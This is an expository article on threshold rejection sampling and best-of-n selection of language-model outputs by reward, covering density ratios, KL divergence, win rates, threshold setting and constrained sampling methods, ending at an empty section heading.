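# Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n selection: two ways to filter a language model's outputs by reward

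## The two selection rules and the quantities used to compare them

For any given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. An output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). A program that generates text usually draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers, some better than others. Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n selection are two rules for drawing several outputs and keeping one, without changing the model.

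Choosing among several outputs could improve accuracy considerably. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, on 27% of its tries. Based on its measured solve rate for each problem, ten tries would include at least one correct solution for 61% of the problems. Achieving that gain requires a way to pick a correct try from the ten.

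The base model is the model that supplies the outputs before any selection. It may already have been fine-tuned extensively. Papers also call it the reference model or reference policy, where "policy" means a probability distribution over outputs, as defined in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Sampling settings count as part of the base model because they change this distribution. For example, a higher temperature makes sampling favour likely tokens less strongly, so the outputs vary more. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of chat models, reports that for a chat model already trained on human preferences, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 outputs and keeping the top one was between 1.2 and 1.3.

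A reward is the number that a scoring model or checker gives to an output for a prompt. A checker can be as simple as a set of unit tests for a program. For qualities that no test captures, researchers train a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and recorded which one they preferred. They then added a layer that outputs a single number to a language model, and trained the model so that the difference between two summaries' numbers predicts the human choice. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance.

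This training uses only the score differences between outputs for the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues fixed it afterwards by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged zero. The choice of zero point hardly matters for best-of-n selection, which only picks the highest score, but it matters more for threshold rejection sampling, because the training doesn't guarantee that a score of 1 means the same quality on two different prompts.

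Scores of either kind can be wrong. Iyengar notes that unit tests, majority votes, language-model judges and reward models all accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. The score used to select outputs is therefore called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which is the quality people want.

### The two rules on the same eight outputs

Threshold rejection runs as follows:

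1. Fix a bar, the lowest acceptable reward.
2. Draw one output from the base model and score it.
3. If its reward reaches the bar, return it. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 2.

Best-of-n runs as follows:

1. Fix a number n.
2. Draw n outputs independently from the base model and score them all.
3. Return the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random.

Suppose that eight draws for one prompt come out in this order, with rewards between 0 and 1:

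| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.7, threshold rejection discards the first two outputs and returns the third, which scores 0.74, without generating the other five. Best-of-8 generates all eight and returns the fifth, which scores 0.93.

Three of the eight outputs meet the threshold. If we shuffle all eight at random, threshold rejection returns whichever of the three comes first, so each has a one-in-three chance, regardless of how far its score exceeds the threshold. Best-of-8 selects by rank, so it returns the top-scoring output, at 0.93, in every order.

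The rules also fail differently. If the threshold were 0.95, none of the eight outputs would pass, and threshold rejection would keep drawing with no limit on the number of draws. Best-of-8 always stops after eight draws, but it would return an output even if all eight were bad.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same distinction between "verification", which accepts or rejects each candidate independently, and "ranking", which picks the best of several. The 0.74 output passes verification regardless of the other candidates, but ranking selects it only if none of them scores higher.

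In practice a threshold filter often works on a fixed batch. Iyengar analyses two selectors, best-of-n and one that draws a set number of candidates and submits a random one of those the checker accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Because the draws are in random order, this is equivalent to submitting the first accepted candidate, so the second selector is threshold rejection with a cap on the number of draws.

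### Where the rules came from

Best-of-n is older than modern language models. Welleck and colleagues trace it to work on parsing from 2005, in which a program listed its N best analyses of a sentence and a scoring function chose among them. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used it as a simple way to optimise summaries for a chosen score, comparing their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic metric for summaries. As n increased, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference, than those selected by the reward models.

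In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the rule to long answers that a version of GPT-3 wrote after searching the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and kept the one their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the project's human demonstrators 56% of the time.

An early threshold filter for language models was meant to stop them producing toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to score toxicity, then sampled up to four continuations of each prompt, stopping at the first with a score below 0.01. If all four failed, the filter returned the least toxic, so the method was threshold rejection with best-of-4 as a fallback. To test the filter, they generated 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with a separate classifier. The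 chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones.

A threshold suits toxicity filtering, where the goal is to keep bad text out and there is little reason to prefer one harmless continuation to another because its toxicity score is a thousandth lower. With answers to questions, it is more natural to want the best one available, as in best-of-n selection.

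### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling draws samples from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. It uses a second distribution that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and a constant M large enough that M times the proposal probability is at least the target probability for every output. The sampler draws an output from the proposal and accepts it with probability equal to the target probability divided by M times the proposal probability. If it rejects the output, it draws again. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly.

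Welleck and colleagues give the example of sampling valid JSON (a format for structured data) by drawing strings from a language model and rejecting every invalid one. The target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings, and the acceptance probability is always 1 or 0. Threshold rejection works the same way but checks whether the reward reaches the threshold instead of whether the string is valid JSON, so it is rejection sampling in the statistician's sense.

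Language-model papers often use "rejection sampling" to mean something other than the threshold rule. Nakano and colleagues describe best-of-n under the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and Stiennon and colleagues write of "best-of-N rejection sampling". *Llama 2* uses the phrase for a training method that draws K outputs per prompt, selects the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the selected outputs. Two later textbooks, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and the one already mentioned, use "best-of-N" for selection when the model is answering and "rejection sampling" for selection followed by fine-tuning. Lambert's chapter in the latter, *Rejection Sampling*, also traces the name back to statistics. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, count both rules as forms of rejection sampling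 and call the threshold version "rewind-and-repeat". Readers therefore have to check which procedure a paper means by the phrase.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) deliberately returns to the older sense of rejection sampling. Its target is the exponential tilt, the base distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β), where the positive number β sets how strongly the reward counts. To sample from this target, the method accepts an output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the output's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, the paper's usual setting, an output one point below the top candidate has a 13.5% chance of acceptance. The method accepts nearly everything when β is large, and only the top candidate, as in *Llama 2*, when β approaches zero.

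With two draws, best-of-n selection can't make any output more than twice as likely as it is under the base model. So the argument that best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model, because nothing keeps it close to the base model, seems too strong when n is small.

The two meanings are nearly the same when the reward is only pass or fail. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes RAFT, a training method also called rejection sampling fine-tuning, as keeping the responses with the highest reward, typically those with a reward of 1. If at least one of n draws passes, best-of-n with random tie-breaking and threshold rejection both return a random passing output. They differ only when every draw fails, because best-of-n then returns a failing output.

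### Density ratio, rank, KL divergence and win rate

Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with three possible outputs, called poor, good and excellent here. The base model produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the threshold is set so that good and excellent outputs pass, the acceptance rate p, which is the probability that one draw passes, is 0.7.

By comparison, best-of-2 returns a poor output only if both draws are poor, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It returns an excellent output if at least one draw is excellent, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The remaining probability, 0.72, is that of returning a good output.

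| Output | Base probability | Rank | Threshold rejection | Density ratio | Best-of-2 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.857 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.143 | 1.43 | 0.19 | 1.90 |

The **density ratio** is an output's probability after selection divided by its probability under the base model. Best-of-2 raises the probability of an excellent output from 0.10 to 0.19, a ratio of 1.9. Threshold rejection removes the poor outputs and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Good and excellent outputs both have a ratio of 1.43, so there are still six good outputs for every excellent one. Best-of-2 reduces that to fewer than four, because best-of-n shifts probability towards the top scores even among acceptable outputs, but it still returns some poor outputs.

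Whether that extra shift helps depends on whether the highest-scoring outputs are better than the other accepted ones. Iyengar explains, in terms of correct answers, that a random choice among accepted candidates has the average precision of everything accepted, while best-of-n approaches the precision at the very top of the score range as n grows. Either can be higher, depending on the checker and the task.

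The **rank** of an output is the share of base-model outputs that score no higher than it does. A good output has rank 0.9, because 90% of draws are good or poor. When no two outputs tie, the rank of a fresh draw is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever scale the reward uses, and a threshold that 30% of draws pass is at rank 0.7. Best-of-n depends only on ranks, so doubling every reward, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, doesn't change which output it selects.

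The **KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average log ratio between their probabilities, with the average taken over the first distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For selection, P is normally the distribution after selection and Q is the base model, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs the rule returns. In the table, the KL divergence is log 1.43, or 0.357 nats, for threshold rejection and 0.145 nats for best-of-2.

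KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With P and Q swapped, it is 0.188 nats for best-of-2 and infinite for threshold rejection, because the base model gives probability 0.3 to poor outputs that the threshold always rejects. The two directions also differ for trained models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) compared GPT-3 with a copy fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and estimated a divergence of 0.12 nats when averaging over text from the original model and 0.55 nats when averaging over text from the fine-tuned one.

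Researchers track KL divergence because they take a small value as a sign that a model has kept its other abilities, a reason Beirami and colleagues also give. The sign is indirect because KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities moved, and a shift of a given size may or may not harm those abilities.

The **win rate** is the probability that a selected output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. A good output beats the 30% of draws that are poor and ties with the 60% that are good, so it wins with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.15 for a poor output and 0.95 for an excellent one. (Beirami and colleagues give 0.3 for a poor output and 0.75 for a good one, which does not fit their definition, since the base model's win rate against itself must be 0.5.) Averaging these probabilities over the outputs each rule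 returns gives a win rate of 0.65 for threshold rejection and 0.626 for best-of-2.

These win rates use the same score as the selection, and human judges can give a very different figure. If no scores tie, the best of 64 draws beats a fresh draw 64 times in 65 on the reward model's scores, because each of the 65 is equally likely to be the highest. When Nakano and colleagues had people compare best-of-64 answers with single answers from the same model, the best-of-64 answers won 68% of the time. Errors in the reward model and disagreement between people probably each account for part of the gap. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

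## What threshold rejection does to the distribution, and how many draws it takes

In the toy model with poor, good and excellent outputs, a bar that excluded only the poor ones left six good outputs for every excellent one, just as in the base model. The same thing happens with any base model and any bar. Write π(y) for the base model's probability of output y, and p for the acceptance rate. Threshold rejection returns an acceptable output y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and draw k is y. Adding these probabilities over every possible k gives

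$$\pi_{\text{acc}}(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\pi(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

for an acceptable output, and zero for any other. This is the base distribution conditioned on passing. The filter deletes everything below the bar and multiplies what remains by 1/p, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Threshold rejection multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. Suppose the base model is 100 times more likely to write that farmers first grew potatoes in South America than that they first grew them in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the first is still 100 times more likely afterwards. Kim and colleagues conclude that filtering doesn't distort the model's knowledge, at least among acceptable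 outputs. Filtering doesn't improve that knowledge either, because it raises the probability of the false sentence by the same factor as the true one. It therefore doesn't remove errors that the reward fails to penalise.

The odds between whole categories of output can change, though. Suppose that 10% of the base model's outputs concern some topic and half of those pass, while 95% of the other outputs pass. Then p is 0.905, and the topic's share of the accepted outputs falls from 10% to 5.5%, even though any two accepted outputs on the topic keep their relative odds.

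### The smallest possible KL divergence

Since every returned output has the density ratio 1/p, the KL divergence is simply the logarithm of that ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{acc}}\,\|\,\pi)=\log\frac{1}{p}$$

Removing the worst 5% of outputs produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. Keeping only the best 1% raises the divergence to 4.6 nats. These figures are totals for a whole output. Averaged over a 500-token answer, 4.6 nats is less than 0.01 nats per token.

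No other distribution confined to acceptable outputs is closer to the base model. To prove it, take any distribution P that never returns an output below the bar. For every acceptable output, π(y) equals p times π_acc(y), so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{p\,\pi_{\text{acc}}(y)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_{\text{acc}})+\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when P and π_acc are the same distribution. Any strict filter's output distribution therefore has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the original model, and only the conditional distribution π_acc reaches that minimum. Kim and colleagues give essentially this proof.

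In the toy model, a rule that always returned a good output would also avoid poor ones, at a KL divergence of 0.511 nats. Excluding poor outputs requires at least 0.357 nats, and the other 0.154 comes from never returning an excellent output.

The result applies only to filters that reject every poor output. In the toy model, best-of-2 had a KL divergence of just 0.145 nats, which was possible because 9% of its outputs were still poor.

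Threshold rejection is also a limiting case of the exponential tilt, which reweights the base distribution by exp(reward/β). If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the tilt multiplies the odds of a pass by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution conditioned on a pass, which is the distribution threshold rejection samples from.

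### The average number of draws

Each draw passes with probability p, so the filter needs 1/p draws on average. This is also the density ratio, and its logarithm is the KL divergence from the base model. For a filter that averages ten draws, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The number of draws needed varies a lot from run to run, so the average alone is an incomplete guide. The chance that K draws all fail is (1 − p)^K. When p is small, about 37% of runs still have no pass after 1/p draws, which is the average number needed. The last column of the table gives the number of draws needed for a 99% chance of at least one pass.

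| Acceptance rate | Density ratio and mean draws | KL divergence (nats) | Draws for a 99% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 459 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 5.30 | 919 |
| 0.0023 | 435 | 6.07 | 2,000 |

The two lowest rates come from experiments by Kim and colleagues. In one, Gemma-2B, a small open model, included the word "amazing" in 30 tokens of free text about once in 435 samples. In the other, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories continued a gloomy opening, and a classifier gave the last sentence a positivity score above 0.98 in about one story in 200. Even these modest-sounding requirements mean that plain rejection needs hundreds of samples, on average, for each one it accepts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guaranteed limit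 on how many samples the filter must reject before one passes.

Kim and colleagues later raised both rates by training a second model to supply the draws, but the resulting samples no longer follow the exact conditional distribution.

Drawing outputs one at a time requires fewer outputs but makes the user wait longer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, argue that generating fewer outputs doesn't justify the wait when a server can generate many in parallel. Their method generates one batch and sometimes a second. It is more likely to stop after the first if that batch was slow, because the second would probably be slow too.

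Threshold rejection can also run in batches without changing its distribution, as long as it picks among the passing outputs by their position in the batch or at random. Returning whichever passing output finishes first would favour short outputs, because they finish sooner.

### Setting the bar

If the threshold is a fixed reward, each prompt has its own acceptance rate. Suppose 90% of answers to an easy question pass, and 1% of answers to a hard one. The filter then shifts the distribution by about 0.1 nats and needs an average of 1.1 draws on the easy question, compared with 4.6 nats and 100 draws on the hard one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, it averages 51 draws per question. The overall pass rate for single draws is 45.5%, which might wrongly suggest an average of about two.

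The alternative is to set the bar at a quantile of the base model's own rewards for the prompt, a rule called a quantilizer. A bar at the 0.9 quantile accepts the top tenth of outputs. If no scores tie, p is 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats, and the average number of draws is ten for every prompt. Ties limit the choice of quantile. In the toy model the only possible acceptance rates are 0.1, 0.7 and 1, and with a pass-or-fail checker, only one bar is useful.

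Setting the threshold at a quantile of each prompt's rewards fixes the average number of draws, but not the quality of the accepted outputs. For the same two questions, suppose that the outputs that clear the fixed threshold are the correct answers, and that the scorer ranks them all above the incorrect ones. On the hard question, the top tenth of outputs contains all the correct answers, but 90% of that tenth is still wrong, so the filter returns a wrong answer 90% of the time. On the easy question, it takes ten draws on average, when the fixed threshold would take 1.1. For rewards that measure correctness, a fixed threshold therefore seems the better choice, provided that the number of draws is practical. Jacobson and colleagues, who convert rewards to ranks in their own method, make a similar exception for correct mathematics or code, noting that these rewards are already comparable across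 prompts and that ranks would optimise only relative performance on each prompt.

Scores from reward models trained on human preferences have no common zero across prompts. Shifting all the scores by one constant, as the summarization project did, does not remove the differences between prompts. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) found that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and reward model. They concluded that a fixed reward threshold is inadequate and used the 99th percentile of each prompt's rewards as their benchmark.

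*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a way to build the bar into the reward model. The people who compare outputs can also reject all of them. From their choices, the model learns a rejection threshold for each prompt as well as the usual differences between outputs, and it subtracts the threshold from every score. A reward of zero then means "only just acceptable" on any prompt, so zero can serve as a common bar. The acceptance rate still varies between prompts, but because some are harder to answer acceptably, not because of an arbitrary offset. How well this works depends on whether the model can predict people's standards on prompts it hasn't seen.

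Quantile thresholds need calibration too, because nobody knows a prompt's reward distribution in advance. Finding the top 1% by sampling would take several hundred draws, which is more than the filter needs on average. That may be acceptable for a prompt that thousands of users send, but not for one that comes up once. Jacobson and colleagues avoid this by fitting a regression on other prompts and using it to predict the rank of the best output in a small batch.

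How high the bar should be depends on what a draw costs. Kalayci and colleagues use a result from economics, Weitzman's solution to the "Pandora's box" problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best prize found. For unlimited draws from one known distribution at a cost c each, the optimal policy is to stop at the first reward r that reaches a bar τ, where τ satisfies

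$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,r-\tau)\big]=c$$

This policy is threshold rejection with the threshold τ set so that the average improvement from one more draw equals the penalty for making it. If the reward is the output's rank, that average improvement is (1 − τ)²/2. A penalty of 0.005 per draw then puts the threshold at rank 0.9, where the acceptance rate is 0.1. Halving that rate to 0.05 makes sense only if the penalty falls to a quarter of its value, 0.00125.

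Since the reward distribution is unknown in practice, Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold while sampling. They start with a deliberately high estimate and stop when the best reward so far reaches the current estimate. On two sets of prompts, with several pairs of language model and reward model, this method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer generations. The reduction comes from prompts where a high-scoring output appears early.

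### What to return when every draw fails

A practical filter has to cap the number of draws. With a cap of four, all four draws fail 6% of the time if p is 0.5, and 66% of the time if p is 0.1.

If sampling stops before any output passes the threshold, one option is to return nothing. The outputs that are returned still follow the conditional distribution exactly, because stopping early doesn't change which acceptable output comes first. But the filter returns nothing more often on hard prompts, so a collection of filtered answers will contain too few answers to those prompts.

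The toxicity filter that Welbl and colleagues built returned the least toxic of its four draws if none passed the threshold. This is equivalent to best-of-4 with all passing scores treated as ties. The result is a random acceptable output if any draw passes, and otherwise the best of four failing outputs. Acceptable outputs therefore keep their relative odds, but their density ratio is slightly lower than under strict threshold rejection. At p = 0.5 it is 1.875 instead of 2, because failing outputs make up 6% of the results. At p = 0.1 the fallback supplies most of the results, so the rule behaves more like best-of-4 than like a threshold.

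Welbl and colleagues also analysed a version with no cap. It accepts every passing output, and accepts a failing one with a small probability ε. An output's probability after filtering is

$$\pi_\varepsilon(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,c(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=p+\varepsilon(1-p)$$

where c(y) is 1 for a pass and ε for a fail. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and p = 0.01, about one returned output in a million is below the bar, which is close to the strict rule. On a prompt where nothing passes, the procedure still ends, but only after 100 million draws on average, and what it returns is an ordinary sample from the base model. Welbl and colleagues regarded this as too slow to use, and that is why their filter had the cap and the fallback.

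The value of ε is mostly theoretical. Researchers commonly judge a language model by its loss, the average negative log probability per token that it assigns to real documents. Under a strict filter, a single rejected document in the test set makes the loss infinite. With ε the loss is finite, and Welbl and colleagues derive a bound on how much the filter can add to it. Z is at most 1 and c(y) is at least ε, so π_ε(y) is at least ε times π(y). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the document's length of n tokens gives

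$$\text{added loss per token}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 10⁻⁸ and a 1,000-token document, the bound is 0.018 nats per token. Their model's ordinary loss was 2.40, so the increase is under 1%. The penalty applies once per document, so it adds less per token in longer documents. The choice of ε also matters little, because going from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes a failing output 10,000 times rarer but only doubles the bound.

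Welbl and colleagues meant this as a warning, because the bound holds for any classifier, including one that flags every text about female actors as toxic. A filter built on that classifier would almost never return such a text, yet the loss per token would barely change. So the small losses they measured for different groups of people can't show that a filter treats those groups fairly.

### Fewer draws from the same distribution

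Plain rejection learns nothing from its failures. If the base model likes to begin a program with a forbidden word, it will go on doing so on draw after draw. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, prevent such repeats when the bar is a rule that a program can check on an unfinished output, such as the grammar of a programming language. Their method, CARS, works as follows:

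1. Draw an output from the current distribution, and return it if it is valid.
2. Whether or not it is valid, go through it position by position and look up which next tokens would have made a valid output impossible.
3. Store these dead ends in a tree of prefixes, and work out how much of the base model's probability leads into them.
4. Lower the probability of each token in proportion to the share of its continuations that the tree now rules out, and draw again.

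The running example for CARS is a grammar for sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1. Suppose the model writes 0++, which is invalid. An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would block only outputs that begin with 0++, which have 9% of the total probability in this example. CARS also blocks outputs that begin with a plus sign or a 2, and outputs in which a second digit follows the first zero. Together these account for more than 60% of the total probability.

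Let m be the share of the base model's probability that the tree hasn't yet ruled out. The adjustment in step 4 gives every remaining output the probability π(y)/m, so their relative odds don't change. The acceptance rate rises from p to p/m, and m cancels, so an accepted output still has probability π(y)/p and the method is exact. As the tree grows, m falls from 1 towards p, so the acceptance rate can only go up. Parys and colleagues also prove that, on average, each draw removes no more probability than the one before. A user can therefore stop growing the tree once further growth no longer helps, and the samples stay exact.

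The comparison of draw counts covers several tasks. The first in the table is to write 100 valid XML files for fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. The second is to write 100 different molecules of a required chemical class in a text notation. The third is to turn questions about databases into SQL queries.

| Task | Plain rejection | Adaptive rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
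| 100 XML files | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 440 |
| 100 molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One SQL query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

The gains are largest when the model seldom satisfies the grammar unaided and the grammar allows few tokens at each position. They were smaller on SQL queries, where about half of plain draws already pass. On a harder task, writing SQL test scripts with the grammar in the prompt, CARS failed to produce 100 valid files within 2,000 draws. It also works poorly when failed draws don't begin the same way. If the only requirement is a particular word at position 20, each failed draw rules out only one of an enormous number of 19-token prefixes.

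For the same reason, CARS offers little help with a threshold on a reward model's score. In general, you can't tell from the first 20 tokens of an answer that every possible ending will score below 0.7. Parys and colleagues say that the method stays exact if it skips positions it can't check, but if it skips all of them, it can block only complete outputs it has already rejected. A long answer almost never comes up twice, so blocking those outputs would save almost no draws.

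### Rejecting single tokens

Checking each token as the model produces it, and redrawing only that token if it fails, can take far fewer draws than redrawing the whole output. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model writes D random bits, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Whole-output rejection needs D × 2^D token draws on average, or about 21 million for 20 bits. If a verifier can determine after each bit whether an acceptable string is still possible, redrawing single bits needs an average of only 2D draws, or 40 for 20 bits.

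The outputs of the token-by-token version no longer follow the conditional distribution. Botta and colleagues prove this with another bit-string example, in which a string is acceptable if it has at least one zero. For three bits, seven strings are acceptable, and threshold rejection returns each with probability 1/7. The token-by-token version accepts anything for the first two bits. If both are ones, it forces a zero at the end, so 110 has probability 1/4 and the other six strings have 1/8 each. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution over all eight strings is 0.173 nats, compared with the minimum of log(8/7), or 0.134.

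Many programs that produce structured text mask invalid tokens, setting their probability to zero at each step. This gives the same distorted distribution as redrawing each token until it is valid. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) therefore treats masking as only an approximation to the conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem by banning the word "malaria". Rejecting whole outputs lowers the probability of an opening that says mosquitoes raise the risk of something, because that opening often leads to the banned word. Masking leaves the opening as likely as before and then forces another word where "malaria" would have appeared.

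This distortion can lower quality. In the SQL experiment by Parys and colleagues, masking needed only one sample per query, but 52.5% of its queries returned the right result, compared with 57.8% for CARS and 57.6% for plain rejection. CARS and plain rejection sample from the same distribution, so their figures should be about equal.

Botta and colleagues then tested a method that can also undo earlier tokens. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the method erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and continues sampling. It can do this only a limited number of times per output (four in the main experiments), after which the verifier has no effect. The verifier is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, so it makes mistakes. Unlike CARS, the method guarantees neither a valid output nor the right distribution.

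In the first experiment, a small model completed 10,000 unusual sequences of brackets. Backtracking reduced the number of invalid completions from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the sampler also excluded the least likely tokens. The second improvement seems to come from replacing the erased tokens with the most probable ones. When the researchers sampled those tokens afresh instead, the count was 246, no better than the 240 without backtracking. The replacement improved accuracy in this case, but it also moves the outputs further from the base distribution, whose relative probabilities threshold rejection preserves among the outputs it accepts.

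The second experiment used CodeLlama, an open model for programming, to write test cases for a simple Python function. With backtracking, the model produced 71.4% of the requested number of distinct, correct tests, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling settings, and it generated only 3% more tokens. The standard errors over five runs were 1.1 and 4.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

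## What best-of-n does to the distribution, and the log n bound

Threshold rejection multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same factor, 1/p. Best-of-n uses a larger factor for outputs that rank higher.

To find the factor, suppose first that no two draws ever tie, so that each draw's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is at most u only if all n of them are, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the highest rank. A single draw from the base model has density 1 at every rank, so this derivative is also the density ratio of an output at rank u:

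$$w(u)=n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

With n = 4, an output at the median becomes half as likely as before, one at rank 0.9 becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the best becomes four times as likely. A threshold at rank 0.7 would remove the median output and make the other two 3.33 times as likely.

Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores, so doubling every score changes a reward model's mean squared error but not which output is selected. For this reason, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that mean squared error is the wrong way to judge a reward model used for best-of-n. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model outputs is better.

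Best-of-n also tilts the base distribution exponentially, but by the logarithm of the rank, with β = 1/(n − 1), rather than by the reward itself. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows this by rewriting n·uⁿ⁻¹ as exp((n − 1) log u + log n).

### Distance from the base model

The KL divergence is the average of log w(u) over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

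$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du$$

The last integral is −1/n, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The win rate follows from the same density. An output at rank u beats a fresh draw with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u over the returned outputs, which is n/(n + 1).

| n | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Median rank returned | Outputs that become less likely |
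|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.841 | 63% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 83% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.175 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 94% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that by n = 64, roughly half of the returned outputs (47% by the formula) come from the top 1% of the base distribution. The scorer's accuracy within that top 1% therefore matters about as much as its accuracy everywhere else.

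A cruder bound, log n, can be proved without calculus. A rule that picks one of n draws can return an output only if the output is among them, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and the KL divergence is at most log n, for any such rule. *ExpBoN* (2026) derives this bound for a version of best-of-n that adds random noise to each score before choosing. If the rewards span a range Δ and the noise has scale λ, the density ratio is also at most exp(Δ/λ), regardless of n.

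In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explained log n as a natural first guess for the KL divergence from the base model, since best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. A threshold that accepts exactly the top 1/n has a KL divergence of log n. The divergence for best-of-n is smaller, by almost one nat when n is large, because the best of n draws often falls below the top 1/n. The chance of this is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 32% for n = 4 and approaches 37% as n grows.

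The divergence grows slowly, since each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws. OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats, as its reinforcement learning runs typically did, would take around 60,000 draws.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

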